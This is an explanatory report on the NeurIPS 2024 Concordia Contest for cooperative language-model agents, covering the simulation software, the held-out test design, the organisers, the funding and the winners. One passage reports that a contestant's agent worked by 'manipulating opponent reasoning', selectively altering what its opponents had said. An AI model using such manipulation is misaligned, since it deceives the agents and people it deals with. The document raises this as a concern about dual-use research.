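# The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest: organisers, funding and the role of the Cooperative AI Foundation

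## The contest, the Concordia software and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Concordia Contest was a competition for builders of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to say and do over many steps. It ran in autumn 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The contest tested cooperation by placing each entry with other agents, some of them unfamiliar, in mixed-motive situations, where the parties' interests partly conflict but all can gain by cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, organised the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. The contest used Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source software for simulations in which agents act and speak in text.

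### A competition at NeurIPS

NeurIPS reviews competitions and gives them a place in its programme, but outside teams propose and run them. Proposals for 2024 were due by 5 April. Under the call for proposals, a committee of specialists judged each one on its scientific question, the soundness and fairness of its evaluation, and its practical plan, including how the team meant to attract entrants. NeurIPS (2024) accepted 16 proposals for the eighth year of its competition track, including the Concordia Contest. Its programme warned that all prizes were tentative and depended solely on each organising team and its sponsors. Acceptance is therefore evidence that reviewers thought the plan was good, but not that NeurIPS paid for any of it.

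Acceptance obliged each organising team to submit a paper on its results the following year. Reviewers could compare the paper with the original proposal and ask for reasons where the two differed. For this contest, the paper is *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). It is the fullest account of how the contest worked, and the organisers wrote it, with many contestants credited alongside them.

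### Cooperative intelligence

The organisers wanted to measure what they call cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, the official page for entrants, defines this as an agent's ability to reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many settings and with many kinds of partner. An agent may meet only one part of this definition, by reaching its goals at the expense of others or by helping others and getting nothing for itself. The page lists the skills that the scenarios were meant to test: promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning (penalising those who do not cooperate).

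Smith and colleagues adapt the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith and colleagues' version adds a wide range of partners and restricts the goals to mutual gains.

### How Concordia works

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), about nine months before the contest. They took its central idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which one player, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens when the other players try to do something. Concordia's game master is a program built around a language model, much like the agents.

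In outline, a round begins when an agent receives observations, plain English sentences about what is going on around it. The agent returns a sentence describing what its character intends to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master treats this as an attempt and generates an event statement, which establishes what actually happened. It then updates what the designers call grounded variables, the quantities that a particular simulation has to track accurately, such as money or votes. If a character tries to pay more than it has, the game master can refuse the payment. Finally, it sends new observations to the characters who would have noticed the event. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) later described the game master's role more broadly, as generating every part of the story that the players' voluntary actions do not directly determine.

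In lightly adapted notation, the two central steps are

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t)) \qquad\qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(w_t), a_t)$$

Here $p$ is the language model, $z_t$ is the agent's working memory at time $t$, and $f^a$ is the code that arranges this memory into a prompt, from which the model produces the action $a_t$. The game master has its own working memory $w_t$ and formatting code $f^e$, and it produces the event $e_t$ in response to the action. Both steps sample from a model's possible outputs, so a second run with the same agent and scenario may go differently.

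An agent's working memory consists of components, each a short text about one matter, such as who the character is, what it plans or what it has just seen. Ordinary code and calls to the language model update these texts, drawing on a long-term store of everything the character has experienced. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed the agents with a theory by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen in mind. According to this theory, people generally act as if they were answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

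### What contestants submitted

Contestants wrote code around a language model but did not change the model itself. Smith and colleagues express an entry as $\pi = \mathrm{LLM}(f(o))$, where $o$ is what the agent observes, LLM is the model, and $f$ is the "scaffolding", the code each team submitted. Scaffolding can store memories, do arithmetic, impose logical rules on a decision, or rewrite a confusing observation before it reaches the model. The organisers gave every team the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and limited how many times an agent could call it at each step. Agents could not use outside services or databases during the evaluation.

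The organisers' reason was fairness, since a team with money could not buy a stronger model and differences in score would reflect differences in design. However, the results concern only a single small model. Conditions were also less fixed than the plan implied. In a survey after the contest, some participants complained that changes to the evaluation model partway through had disrupted their baselines. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its own report, *Concordia Contest*, that taking code submissions while the Concordia codebase was still changing had been a significant technical challenge.

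### The labour strike, and four other settings

One of the five settings is a labour dispute. The characters are workers, a labour organiser and a boss, and the story runs over several days. Each worker can strike or go to work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages, and every worker benefits. But a worker who goes to work earns that day's wage.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five workers and the boss gives in once four of them stay out. A worker who expects three colleagues to strike has good reason to join them, because a fourth absence wins the raise. If only one colleague is likely to strike, a worker who joins loses a day's pay for nothing. A worker who is sure that all four colleagues will strike can go in, earn the day's wage and still get the raise. But if two workers reason this way, only three stay out and the strike fails.

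So the right choice depends on what the others will do, and in Concordia the characters can discuss it. An agent playing a worker may try to persuade a hesitant colleague in the evening, then have to decide the next morning whether to believe the answer. The game master determines the consequences of each choice, and because the agents keep memories, a worker who broke the strike on Monday may face suspicion on Tuesday. Before the contest began, the organisers had listed persuasion, calculation and discouraging antisocial behaviour as the abilities they expected this setting to require.

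The other four settings were a reality show built on classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group of friends choosing which pub to go to, fruit merchants haggling over prices, and the elders of two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

In every setting, a scoring component based on a language model scored each agent's outcome, and the ranking was based on these individual scores. The organisers used individual scores to measure cooperation because they chose "cooperation-eliciting" settings, in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes up chances for mutual gain. The strike partly conflicts with this assumption, because a worker who goes in while the others stay out does best that day. Smith and colleagues concede that such short-term temptations existed and write that giving in to them "typically" lowered an agent's own result as well as the group's. How well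 an individual score measures cooperation depends on how often that was true.

### Phases and tests

The contest had a development phase and an evaluation phase. During development, a team could submit its agent once every 24 hours, run it in published scenarios and see its score on a public leaderboard. These scores did not count towards the final ranking. For the evaluation, the organisers used 14 held-out scenarios, which contestants had not seen during development.

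The organisers made the held-out scenarios by varying the time, the place and the number of players within the same five settings. They also brought in new background players, which were agents they had written for the entries to interact with. Contestants could therefore prepare for the underlying problems, such as strikes, but not for the specific partners and circumstances. They also could not tailor an agent to one character, because each copy received a life history, with memories and personality traits, that its author did not know in advance.

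Each scenario put the submitted agent in either the majority or the minority. In majority tests, which the organisers called "resident", most of the characters ran the contestant's code and a few were background players. In the strike, this would mean a workforce of near-copies with one or two outsiders. These tests checked whether cooperation held up, particularly if the outsiders were uncooperative. In minority ("visitor") tests, the submitted agent joined a group of background players who already had their own way of behaving, which it had to work out and fit in with. Some of the background groups in the evaluation offered no real opportunity to cooperate, and the organisers included them to see whether an agent would notice.

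After this round, the best entries played against one another to decide the final ranking. Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. They list six agents in the results for the final, but one is the "rational agent" they use elsewhere as a baseline, so it seems that five contestants' entries reached the final.

### The calendar

The first event was a hackathon from 6 to 8 September 2024, which the Foundation ran with Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation. Contest entrants did not have to attend, but it gave them an early chance to try customising Concordia agents. According to CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement posted on an MIT research centre's site on 3 September, the development phase would begin on 10 September. The official contest page gives 18 September, and the results paper gives a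 third date.

| Step | CBMM, 3 September 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, contest page | Smith and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development begins | 10 September | 18 September | 15 September |
| Development ends | 31 October | 31 October | 15 November |
| Final submissions due | no date | no date | 19 November |
| Finalists or winners notified | 20 November | 20 November | no date |
| Entry details due | 3 December | 3 December | no date |

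The announced start thus moved back by eight days. For the beginning of development, 18 September is the safer date, since it comes from the page that contestants had to plan by. The end date is less certain. An extension into mid-November would explain the later dates in the results paper, but if final submissions came in on 19 November, the organisers could hardly have evaluated them and told the finalists a day later. Either the finalists were also told later than planned or one of the dates is wrong. In any case, the contest ran later than NeurIPS had recommended, which was for competitions to launch in May and finish by the end of October.

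The contest ended with a two-hour session at the conference on Sunday 15 December. Smith was to open it at 9 a.m. Pacific time with *Welcome*. The programme included *Measuring Cooperative Intelligence*, a talk by Hammond (2024) on how and why to measure cooperation, and *Introducing The Concordia Contest*, a talk by Vezhnevets (2024) on the software. Teams had a slot from 10 a.m. for short talks on their designs, followed by the announcement of the winners at 10:45.

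### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation says its mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, "for the benefit of all". Advanced AI here means both today's best systems and the more powerful ones the foundation expects over the next 10 to 20 years. When choosing what to support, it asks whether the work is important, whether someone else would do it anyway, and whether progress is likely.

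The Cooperative AI Foundation mostly helps other people do research. It makes grants, including for new benchmark environments and measures of cooperative success, funds students, organises workshops at machine-learning conferences and hosts online seminars. The posts listed on its site up to September 2026 cover much the same kind of work, including doctoral fellowships, summer schools and a joint call for research on the safety of interacting agents.

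The Cooperative AI Foundation first set out its plans in Cooperative AI's *Activities* (2021), where it undertook to explore further ways of helping the field grow, "including administering prizes and hosting tournaments". The Concordia Contest fits that description, and it followed another cooperation contest at NeurIPS in 2023. In March 2025, the Foundation said the contest's main goal had been to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, and the secondary goal had been to find out which agent designs cooperate better.

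The Foundation also worries that its own field could do harm, because skill at understanding other agents helps with deception and manipulation as well as cooperation. Likewise, an agent that can bind itself to an agreement can also bind itself to a threat. The Foundation therefore wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that reliably raise social welfare than on abilities that can as easily do harm. A contest does not by itself separate these two kinds of ability. The organisers had labelled four of the five settings as calling for persuasion, and one team told them that its agent worked by "manipulating opponent reasoning", repeating what its opponents had said they would do and selectively altering it.

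## Who organised the contest

About twenty people from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities were named as organisers of the Concordia Contest. In the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), the Foundation's trustees wrote that it had organised the contest, and they named no partner. On the contest page, the Foundation shares the credit with "colleagues from" Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and UCL (University College London). This wording suggests that individual researchers took part, not that their universities were organisers.

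### Three lists of names

NeurIPS named 15 people in the competition programme it announced in June 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest page lists 19 people, 14 as organisers and five as an advisory board. The results paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025, has 18 lead authors, and the preprint lists contestants separately after them.

| Person | NeurIPS programme | Cooperative AI Foundation, contest page | Smith and colleagues, results paper |
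|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler Smith | MATS | Organiser; the Foundation | The Foundation, Oxford |
| Lewis Hammond | The Foundation, Oxford | Organiser; the Foundation, Oxford | The Foundation, Oxford |
| Jesse Clifton | The Foundation, Center on Long-Term Risk | Organiser; Macroscopic Ventures | The Foundation, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Akbir Khan | The Foundation, UCL | Organiser; Anthropic | – |
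| Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, John Agapiou, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, Jayd Matyas, Joel Z. Leibo | Google DeepMind | Organisers; Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Danny Karmon | Google Research | Organiser; Google DeepMind | Google Research |
| Minsuk Chang | – | Organiser; Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Rakshit Trivedi | MIT | Organiser; MIT | MIT |
| Marwa Abdulhai | UC Berkeley | Organiser; UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
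| Oliver Slumbers | – | Organiser; UCL | – |
| Natasha Jaques | Google DeepMind, Washington | Adviser; Washington, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, Washington |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Adviser; MIT | MIT |
| Tim Baarslag | CWI, Utrecht | Adviser; CWI, Eindhoven, Utrecht | CWI, Utrecht |
| José Hernández-Orallo | – | Adviser; Valencia | Valencia, Cambridge |
| Sergey Levine | – | Adviser; UC Berkeley | – |
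| Manfred Diaz | – | – | Quebec AI Institute |
| Marko Tesic | – | – | Cambridge |

Fourteen people are on all three lists. Everyone listed in the NeurIPS programme is also on the contest page, which adds Slumbers and Chang as organisers and Levine and Hernández-Orallo as advisers. The results paper does not list Khan, Slumbers or Levine as lead authors, but it does list Diaz and Tesic, who are on neither of the other lists.

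The results paper also cites the team's original proposal to NeurIPS, which lists 17 names, the 15 in the programme plus Slumbers and Chang. Proposals were due in April 2024, two months before the programme came out. Either NeurIPS left Slumbers and Chang out of the programme, or the team added them to the proposal's record later. Levine and Hernández-Orallo are not among the 17, so they probably joined after NeurIPS accepted the contest.

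The absence of a name from the paper is weak evidence about who organised the contest. Khan may have done much of the planning and none of the writing, and a newcomer may have worked only on the analysis. One of the paper's methods infers each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores, using a technique that Hernández-Orallo helped develop. Tesic works at the Cambridge research centre where Hernández-Orallo also has a post, which may be why Tesic joined.

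The lists give different jobs for some people, evidently because the Foundation updated the contest page after the event. The page lists Khan at the AI company Anthropic and Clifton at Macroscopic Ventures, the Foundation's main donor, whereas the NeurIPS programme lists both at the Foundation. The programme is the better guide to where people worked in 2024.

### The Foundation's people

Chandler Smith was the contest's most visible organiser. Smith opened the NeurIPS session with a welcome and closed it with the *Winner Announcement*. In March 2025, Smith wrote the Foundation's account of the contest. Smith is also first author of the results paper.

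It is less clear when Smith joined the Foundation. The programme lists Smith's affiliation as MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while the contest page lists Smith as a research engineer at the Foundation. The Foundation's staff page lists Smith as a research analyst, and its 2024 report included plans to recruit two research analysts in 2025. Smith may therefore have represented the contest publicly before taking a permanent job at the Foundation. The byline on the March 2025 account now gives Oxford and Google DeepMind as affiliations, which looks like another later update.

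Lewis Hammond had the clearest authority over the Foundation's part in the contest. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), the acting executive director became research director that year and began to run the charity jointly with a new managing director. Hammond was the research director and held that post throughout the contest. David Norman, the managing director, is not on any of the lists.

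Clifton and Khan both worked for the Foundation. Clifton was also at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, and Khan was also a doctoral student at UCL.

The Foundation had six employees in 2024, according to Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a copy of the charity's entry in the official register. That was a small staff for running a contest that needed its own simulations, scoring and software support. Much of the technical experience was at Google DeepMind.

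### Google DeepMind, Concordia and Melting Pot

Seven of the 14 organisers on the contest page worked at Google DeepMind: Vezhnevets, Agapiou, Duéñez-Guzmán, Matyas, Karmon, Chang and Leibo. The count is six without Karmon, whom both NeurIPS and the results paper list at Google Research, another part of the same company. Jaques, one of the advisers, worked at the University of Washington and had a second job at Google DeepMind.

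Six of these seven organisers had helped to create the Concordia software. The 2023 paper that introduced it has ten authors, with Vezhnevets first, Leibo last, and Agapiou, Matyas, Duéñez-Guzmán and Karmon in between. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who guided it. Consistent with this convention, the notice for Vezhnevets's talk at the contest session describes Vezhnevets as "a core engineer" on Concordia.

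Vezhnevets and Leibo had also helped devise the contest's testing method several years before Concordia. It comes from Melting Pot, a test suite for groups of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) lists Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán, Vezhnevets and Agapiou as equal contributors.

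Their starting point was a practical difficulty. To find out whether an agent has learned something general, researchers need to test it in situations it has not met before, but building each new test world takes about as much work as building a computer game. Leibo and colleagues' solution was to keep the world and change the company. They trained groups of agents to serve only as background players, then put the agents under test among them. They summarised the idea as an equation:

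$$\text{substrate} + \text{background population} = \text{scenario}$$

The substrate is the physical setting and its rules. One substrate can produce many scenarios with different partners, because an agent that has learned to get on with one group may fail with another. The score for a scenario is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

Leibo and colleagues explain why the mix of players matters with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or so popular that they mostly meet one another, and the cars have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore has both visitor (minority) and resident (majority) scenarios. It also has a third kind, without background players, in which every player is a copy of the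 same agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The 2021 version of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 250, built on over 50 substrates, and adds settings in which players have different roles. The same four people again share equal credit, with Agapiou now listed first.

The Concordia Contest kept the separation between settings and background players, and the resident and visitor tests, but used language-model agents instead of reinforcement-learning agents. The organisers wrote the background players instead of training them. The papers show that Vezhnevets and Leibo were central to both the software and the method, but not who wrote the contest's five settings.

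Many of the organisers had worked together on the 2023 contest, which the Foundation ran with Google DeepMind and MIT using Melting Pot. The report on that contest, as Smith and colleagues cite it, lists nine of the Concordia Contest's 14 organisers and three of its five advisers as authors, with Trivedi first. It does not list Smith or Abdulhai, who are the first two names on the Concordia results paper.

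### The universities and Apart Research

Most of the university organisers were early in their careers. Trivedi was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, Abdulhai was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Slumbers and Khan were doctoral students at UCL.

The advisory board was more senior. Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaques at Washington were assistant professors, and Levine was an associate professor at UC Berkeley. Baarslag was a senior researcher at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and also had a post at Utrecht University. Hernández-Orallo was a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València. The Foundation's list of institutions whose staff it worked with omits Washington, CWI, Utrecht and Valencia, which were represented only by advisers.

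The contest page does not explain what the advisers did. Hernández-Orallo joined Leibo and two outside researchers for a panel discussion at the NeurIPS event, and four of the five advisers co-wrote the results paper. The published version, by Smith and colleagues, lists these four and Leibo last, after more than sixty contestants. This order keeps the distinction between organisers and advisers and puts Leibo in the senior position.

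Apart Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the September hackathon with the Foundation, is not on any of the three lists. Its known role was to help recruit and prepare contestants. The notice that CBMM posted at MIT described the hackathon as a precursor to the contest, and the Cooperative AI Foundation later wrote that some teams had met there. Two contestants credited in the results paper, Akash Kundu and Jord Nguyen, gave Apart Research as their affiliation, but the affiliations come partly from a survey after the contest, so they may have joined after the hackathon.

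### Overlapping posts

Several people held posts at more than one of the organisations behind the contest. The Foundation's website lists their current roles, mostly without dates, so other records are needed to show which posts they held in autumn 2024.

Allan Dafoe chaired the Foundation's board throughout the contest. Open Charities lists Dafoe as a trustee from 30 June 2021, and the Foundation's 2024 report names Dafoe as chair until 14 May 2025. The Foundation's website describes Dafoe as a research scientist at "DeepMind". The company became Google DeepMind in 2023, so this entry probably predates the contest, and Dafoe was very likely working there at the time.

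The website lists Leibo and Jaques as advisers to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a separate role from Jaques's place on the contest's advisory board. It is unclear whether they became advisers by the time of the contest or afterwards. At the end of 2023, the Foundation expected some leading researchers to take up official advisory roles during 2024, but it did not name them.

Thore Graepel, the last author of the 2021 Melting Pot paper, became a trustee on 2 October 2025. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, wrote that Graepel had "recently returned" to Google DeepMind after working at Altos Labs. Graepel therefore became a trustee after the contest, and probably returned to Google DeepMind after it too. Graepel also has a part-time chair in machine learning at UCL, and may already have held it during the contest.

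Clifton became a trustee on 6 June 2025, the day R. Donnelly, one of the five founding trustees, resigned. The date of Clifton's move to Macroscopic Ventures is unknown, but neither the NeurIPS programme nor the results paper mentions Macroscopic beside Clifton's name. Clifton already had an indirect connection to the donor, whose past grantees include both of Clifton's 2024 affiliations, the Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

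Some of these relationships are older than the Foundation, whose first trustees took office in 2021. In 2020, Dafoe, Leibo and Graepel wrote a paper on open problems in cooperative AI with five others, two of whom, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson, are now advisers to the Foundation. In such a small field, it is unsurprising that the Foundation chose Google DeepMind's software for its contest and found organisers among the people who wrote it.

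The overlap does not prove that Google DeepMind controlled the contest, or that Dafoe arranged the collaboration. The trustees set the Foundation's overall direction but left daily management to Hammond and Norman. Individual spending decisions went to the trustees only above £200,000, far more than the prizes, travel grants and compute credits on offer. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. The Foundation named three winning teams and two honourable mentions, all either independent or from institutions with no organiser on the lists.

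The results paper has a more definite problem of independence. Smith and colleagues conclude that Concordia "enabled a clear and interpretable evaluation", but six of the 18 lead authors had helped to write Concordia. The paper went through anonymous review at NeurIPS, and Smith and colleagues report some unwelcome findings, including that several contestants told them their agents had scored much better in development than in the final evaluation. Even so, the praise for the software is best read as its makers' own opinion.

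### Who did how much

None of the three lists shows who did what. The order of names, which changes between documents, offers a few hints. Trivedi is second in the NeurIPS programme and fifth in the results paper, Clifton moves from third to eighth, and Abdulhai from sixth to second. Trivedi and Clifton may have done more of the planning and Abdulhai more of the analysis, but authors also order names by seniority or convention.

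Other records link a few tasks to particular people or organisations. The contact address in the NeurIPS programme belonged to the Foundation, which suggests its staff handled enquiries. Google DeepMind hosted the Concordia code, and Smith, Hammond and Vezhnevets spoke at the event. Smith and colleagues credit only "The Contest designers" for the background players, which largely determined how hard the tests were. These designers could have been Google DeepMind's engineers, the Foundation's staff, the doctoral students or some combination.

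## Who paid for the contest and what the money covered

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the Concordia Contest, according to the foundation's contest page and the results paper by Smith and colleagues. In the paper, Smith and colleagues thank both for their "generous sponsorship". They also thank Codabench, the website that received the contestants' submissions and ran the leaderboard, for its help with hosting. Neither document gives the amount either sponsor paid.

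### What the sponsors promised and what contestants received

The contest page listed $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in compute credits, which pay for a contestant's use of computers or language models. The September hackathon had a separate prize pool of $2,000, according to CBMM, bringing the total to $72,000.

| Item | Announced in 2024 | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
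| Contest prizes | $10,000 | no figure |
| Travel grants | $10,000 | no figure |
| Compute credits | $50,000 | $33,000 |
| **Contest total** | **$70,000** | – |
| Hackathon prizes | $2,000 | no figure |
| **Total with hackathon** | **$72,000** | – |

In March 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that contestants had received $33,000 in computing support "thanks to DeepMind's co-sponsorship". This was less than the announced $50,000, and the Foundation did not explain the difference. The wording suggests that Google DeepMind covered the computing support, but does not make clear whether the company provided all of it, or whether it gave cash or free use of computers.

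The $33,000 in credits would have come to $1,320 each if shared equally among the 25 teams that submitted final agents. The real distribution was probably much less even, because the credits were for people from under-resourced and underrepresented groups, who had to apply by 5 October. The published calendar left successful applicants at most 26 of the development phase's 43 days to use their credits, although the apparent extension into November would have added about two weeks.

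Of the 20 teams that answered the organisers' survey after the contest, 14 still felt held back by limited computing resources, which restricted how much they could test their agents and experiment with different models. The other six had enough. Smith and colleagues do not report which of these teams had received credits, so the survey does not show whether the money reached the teams that needed it most.

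The only figures for the prizes and travel grants are the ones announced in advance. The Foundation's report names the winners but does not mention prize money. It notes that some of them could not come to NeurIPS, but not whether anyone received help with travel. The organisers probably paid the prizes, but no published record confirms it.

### The winners

The table lists the three winning teams and two honourable mentions. Its last two columns give each agent's position in the main evaluation and the final, as Smith and colleagues report them. Both rankings are based on Elo ratings, which were devised for chess and depend on a competitor's results against others.

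| Award | Agent | Team | Affiliation given by the Foundation | Evaluation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | taehun_cgcal | Taehun Cha | Korea University | 4th | 1st |
| Second place | fluffyagent_v16 | Avinaash Anand K | Independent | 2nd | 2nd |
| Third place | hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 | Hyeonggeun Yun | Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer | 5th | 3rd |
| Honourable mention | super_agent | Sneheel Sarangi, Chetan Talele | Independent | 3rd | 4th |
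| Honourable mention | In2AI Megamind | Aleksey Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev, Ilya Makarov | Coframe | 1st | 6th |

The organisers' "rational agent" came fifth in the final, ahead of Megamind, which had led the main evaluation. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting methods, which treat the test results as ballots. All three methods gave the same top three as Elo, in the same order, so the awards did not depend on the choice of Elo.

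Each of the three winners worked alone, and their designs had little in common. Cha's agent looked for common ground between the other characters while tracking its own expected profit. Anand's agent first identified the situation and the other agents, then reasoned about them with a prompt that cast the model as a trusted adviser. Yun's agent used loss aversion, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. It gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss.

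It is unclear how the organisers divided the $10,000 or whether an honourable mention came with any money. The contest page and the September announcement give only the total, and the rules printed in the results paper do not mention a split. Under those rules, the organisers could withhold prizes from a team that did not release its source code. Every team in the evaluation had to show its code to the organisers privately, but a team that wanted only a place on the leaderboard did not have to make it public.

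### Co-authorship of the results paper

The organisers also promised to invite top performers to co-author the paper on the contest. NeurIPS had begun that year to require competition reports written jointly by organisers and participants, so the contest had to offer some participants co-authorship. For a student or an independent researcher, a paper at a leading conference could easily be worth more than a share of $10,000.

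The organisers gave this reward more widely than they had promised. The preprint credits 68 of the 197 participants, about a third, for "notable contributions". They include all eight members of the winning and honourably mentioned teams, as well as members of teams that finished near the bottom. Crediting so many people suited the Foundation's aim of building a research community and cost almost nothing.

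### Why every agent ran on Gemma 2

Cost also influenced the choice of language model. Each call to a model costs money, and with 878 submission attempts, a more expensive model could have raised the organisers' bill considerably. Partly to control costs, the contest limited the number of calls an agent could make at each step. According to the rules, the limit provided "a predictable upper bound on evaluation time and associated costs".

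The organisers chose the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 after comparing it with other models, including Llama and Mistral models. Smith and colleagues write that it gave the best performance for its cost, but they do not publish the scores or prices behind this judgement, so outsiders cannot check it.

The comparison matters because Gemma 2 is a Google model and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest. The company stood to gain some publicity, and many outside developers would be building on its model. The organisers' explanation is still plausible, because Gemma 2 is free to download and a small model was an obvious choice for a contest with a limited budget. Smith and colleagues also criticise the model in the results paper, attributing many of the agents' failures to its limitations. It sometimes produced no meaningful output at all.

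The single model was also meant to keep the contest fair, but money could still help during development. Contestants could experiment with most other models while building their agents, and a team with more computing power could run more simulations and find more faults before submitting. The 14 teams that felt short of resources were describing this kind of disadvantage. The compute credits could reduce it only for the teams that received them.

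The budget limited the research as well: Smith and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the agents on other models.

### The Foundation's donor

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own money came almost entirely from one donor. In 2021, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to the new charity, according to an early version of its website. The Foundation now credits a $15 million commitment to Macroscopic Ventures.

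The nonprofit Polaris Ventures was founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and changed its name in July 2022, according to its EA Forum wiki entry, last edited in December 2023. By 2026, the entry was titled "Macroscopic Ventures".

The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts support the second change of name. In its 2023 accounts, the Foundation reported a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. A year later, it reported one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The two amounts are the same at about $1.27 to the pound. This commitment may be part of the original $15 million, but the accounts do not connect them.

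Macroscopic Ventures, Clifton's later employer, provided 99% of the Foundation's income in 2023. In 2024, it paid $3.0 million (about £2.36 million) of the Foundation's total income of £2,368,177. Almost all the money the Foundation spent on the contest must therefore have come from Macroscopic Ventures.

There is no sign that the donor asked for the contest or set money aside for it. British charities must account separately for "restricted" funds, those given for a particular purpose. The Foundation had none in 2024, so its trustees could spend the money on any of the charity's aims. But the contest did match the donor's interests. Macroscopic Ventures lists cooperative AI among its ways of reducing the risk of catastrophic conflict, and in 2021 it also committed $3 million to a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

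### The contest in the Foundation's accounts

The Foundation's audited accounts for 2024 are the most reliable financial record connected with the contest, but they have no separate line for it. The Foundation paid for the 2023 contest through a grant to MIT. *Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* lists no such grant for Concordia, so any money the Foundation spent on the 2024 contest is probably spread among its ordinary costs.

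| Foundation spending in 2024 | Amount | Possible contest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | £1,028,238 | Perhaps a few small payments |
| Staff | £381,545 | Time spent running the contest |
| Events | £249,931 | Prizes, travel grants, the NeurIPS session |
| Consulting | £49,637 | Unknown |
| Grantmaking costs | £2,730 | Unlikely |
| Support costs | £19,806 | Some travel |
| **Total** | **£1,731,887** | |

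The right-hand column is inferred from the category names. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, part of the official register of charities, gives the same total, rounded, but no further detail about the contest.

The accounts list two small grants that may be relevant. One is £706 "to support conference attendance". The announced travel grants were worth about £7,900, so if the Foundation spent nothing else on them, contestants received less than a tenth of the amount offered. But the Foundation may have recorded travel grants under events, or the £706 may be unrelated to the contest. The other grant is £1,495 to "MLChallenges", a name that suggests machine-learning competitions, but the accounts don't include the payment's purpose.

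The grants to individuals were all doctoral fellowships, so they did not include the prizes. If the Foundation paid the prizes, it most likely counted them as an event cost. Its accounting rules require it to record a cost once it is obliged to pay, and the organisers announced the winners in December, so payment in early 2025 would not explain why the prizes are missing from the grants.

Spending on events was about £100,000 higher than in 2023, but this is poor evidence of what the contest cost, because that total presumably includes a four-day summer school with 46 attendees and a three-day retreat with 38, both in California.

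Google DeepMind's $33,000 in computing support does not appear in the accounts either, and the company probably gave it directly to contestants. The support was worth about £26,000, more than the £8,165 the Foundation received from everything except grants. The accounts also show no restricted income, where money given specifically for contestants' computing should have appeared. The much larger grants figure could still include the support, because the Foundation rounded its donor's payment to the nearest $100,000.

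Even if the Foundation had paid for everything announced, including the hackathon prizes, the cost would have been about £57,000, or 3% of its spending that year. The two sponsors have since joined two other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents, according to the Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

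The contest certainly cost more than the value of its awards, because people had to build the test scenarios, help contestants and analyse the results. The Foundation did not publish how much time its staff spent on the contest. Google DeepMind has not put a price on its engineers' work, which may have been worth more than all the prizes and credits together.

Running the simulations also cost money. The organisers had to score agents throughout the development phase, test the 25 final entries and their own baseline agents, and hold the final. The $33,000 was support for contestants, so it probably did not cover this work, and neither sponsor has said who paid for it. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), which summarises the Foundation's review of its own work up to the end of 2024, calls the contest successful and reports the numbers of participants and submissions, but gives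 no cost.

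## The contest within the Foundation's work on benchmarks and competitions

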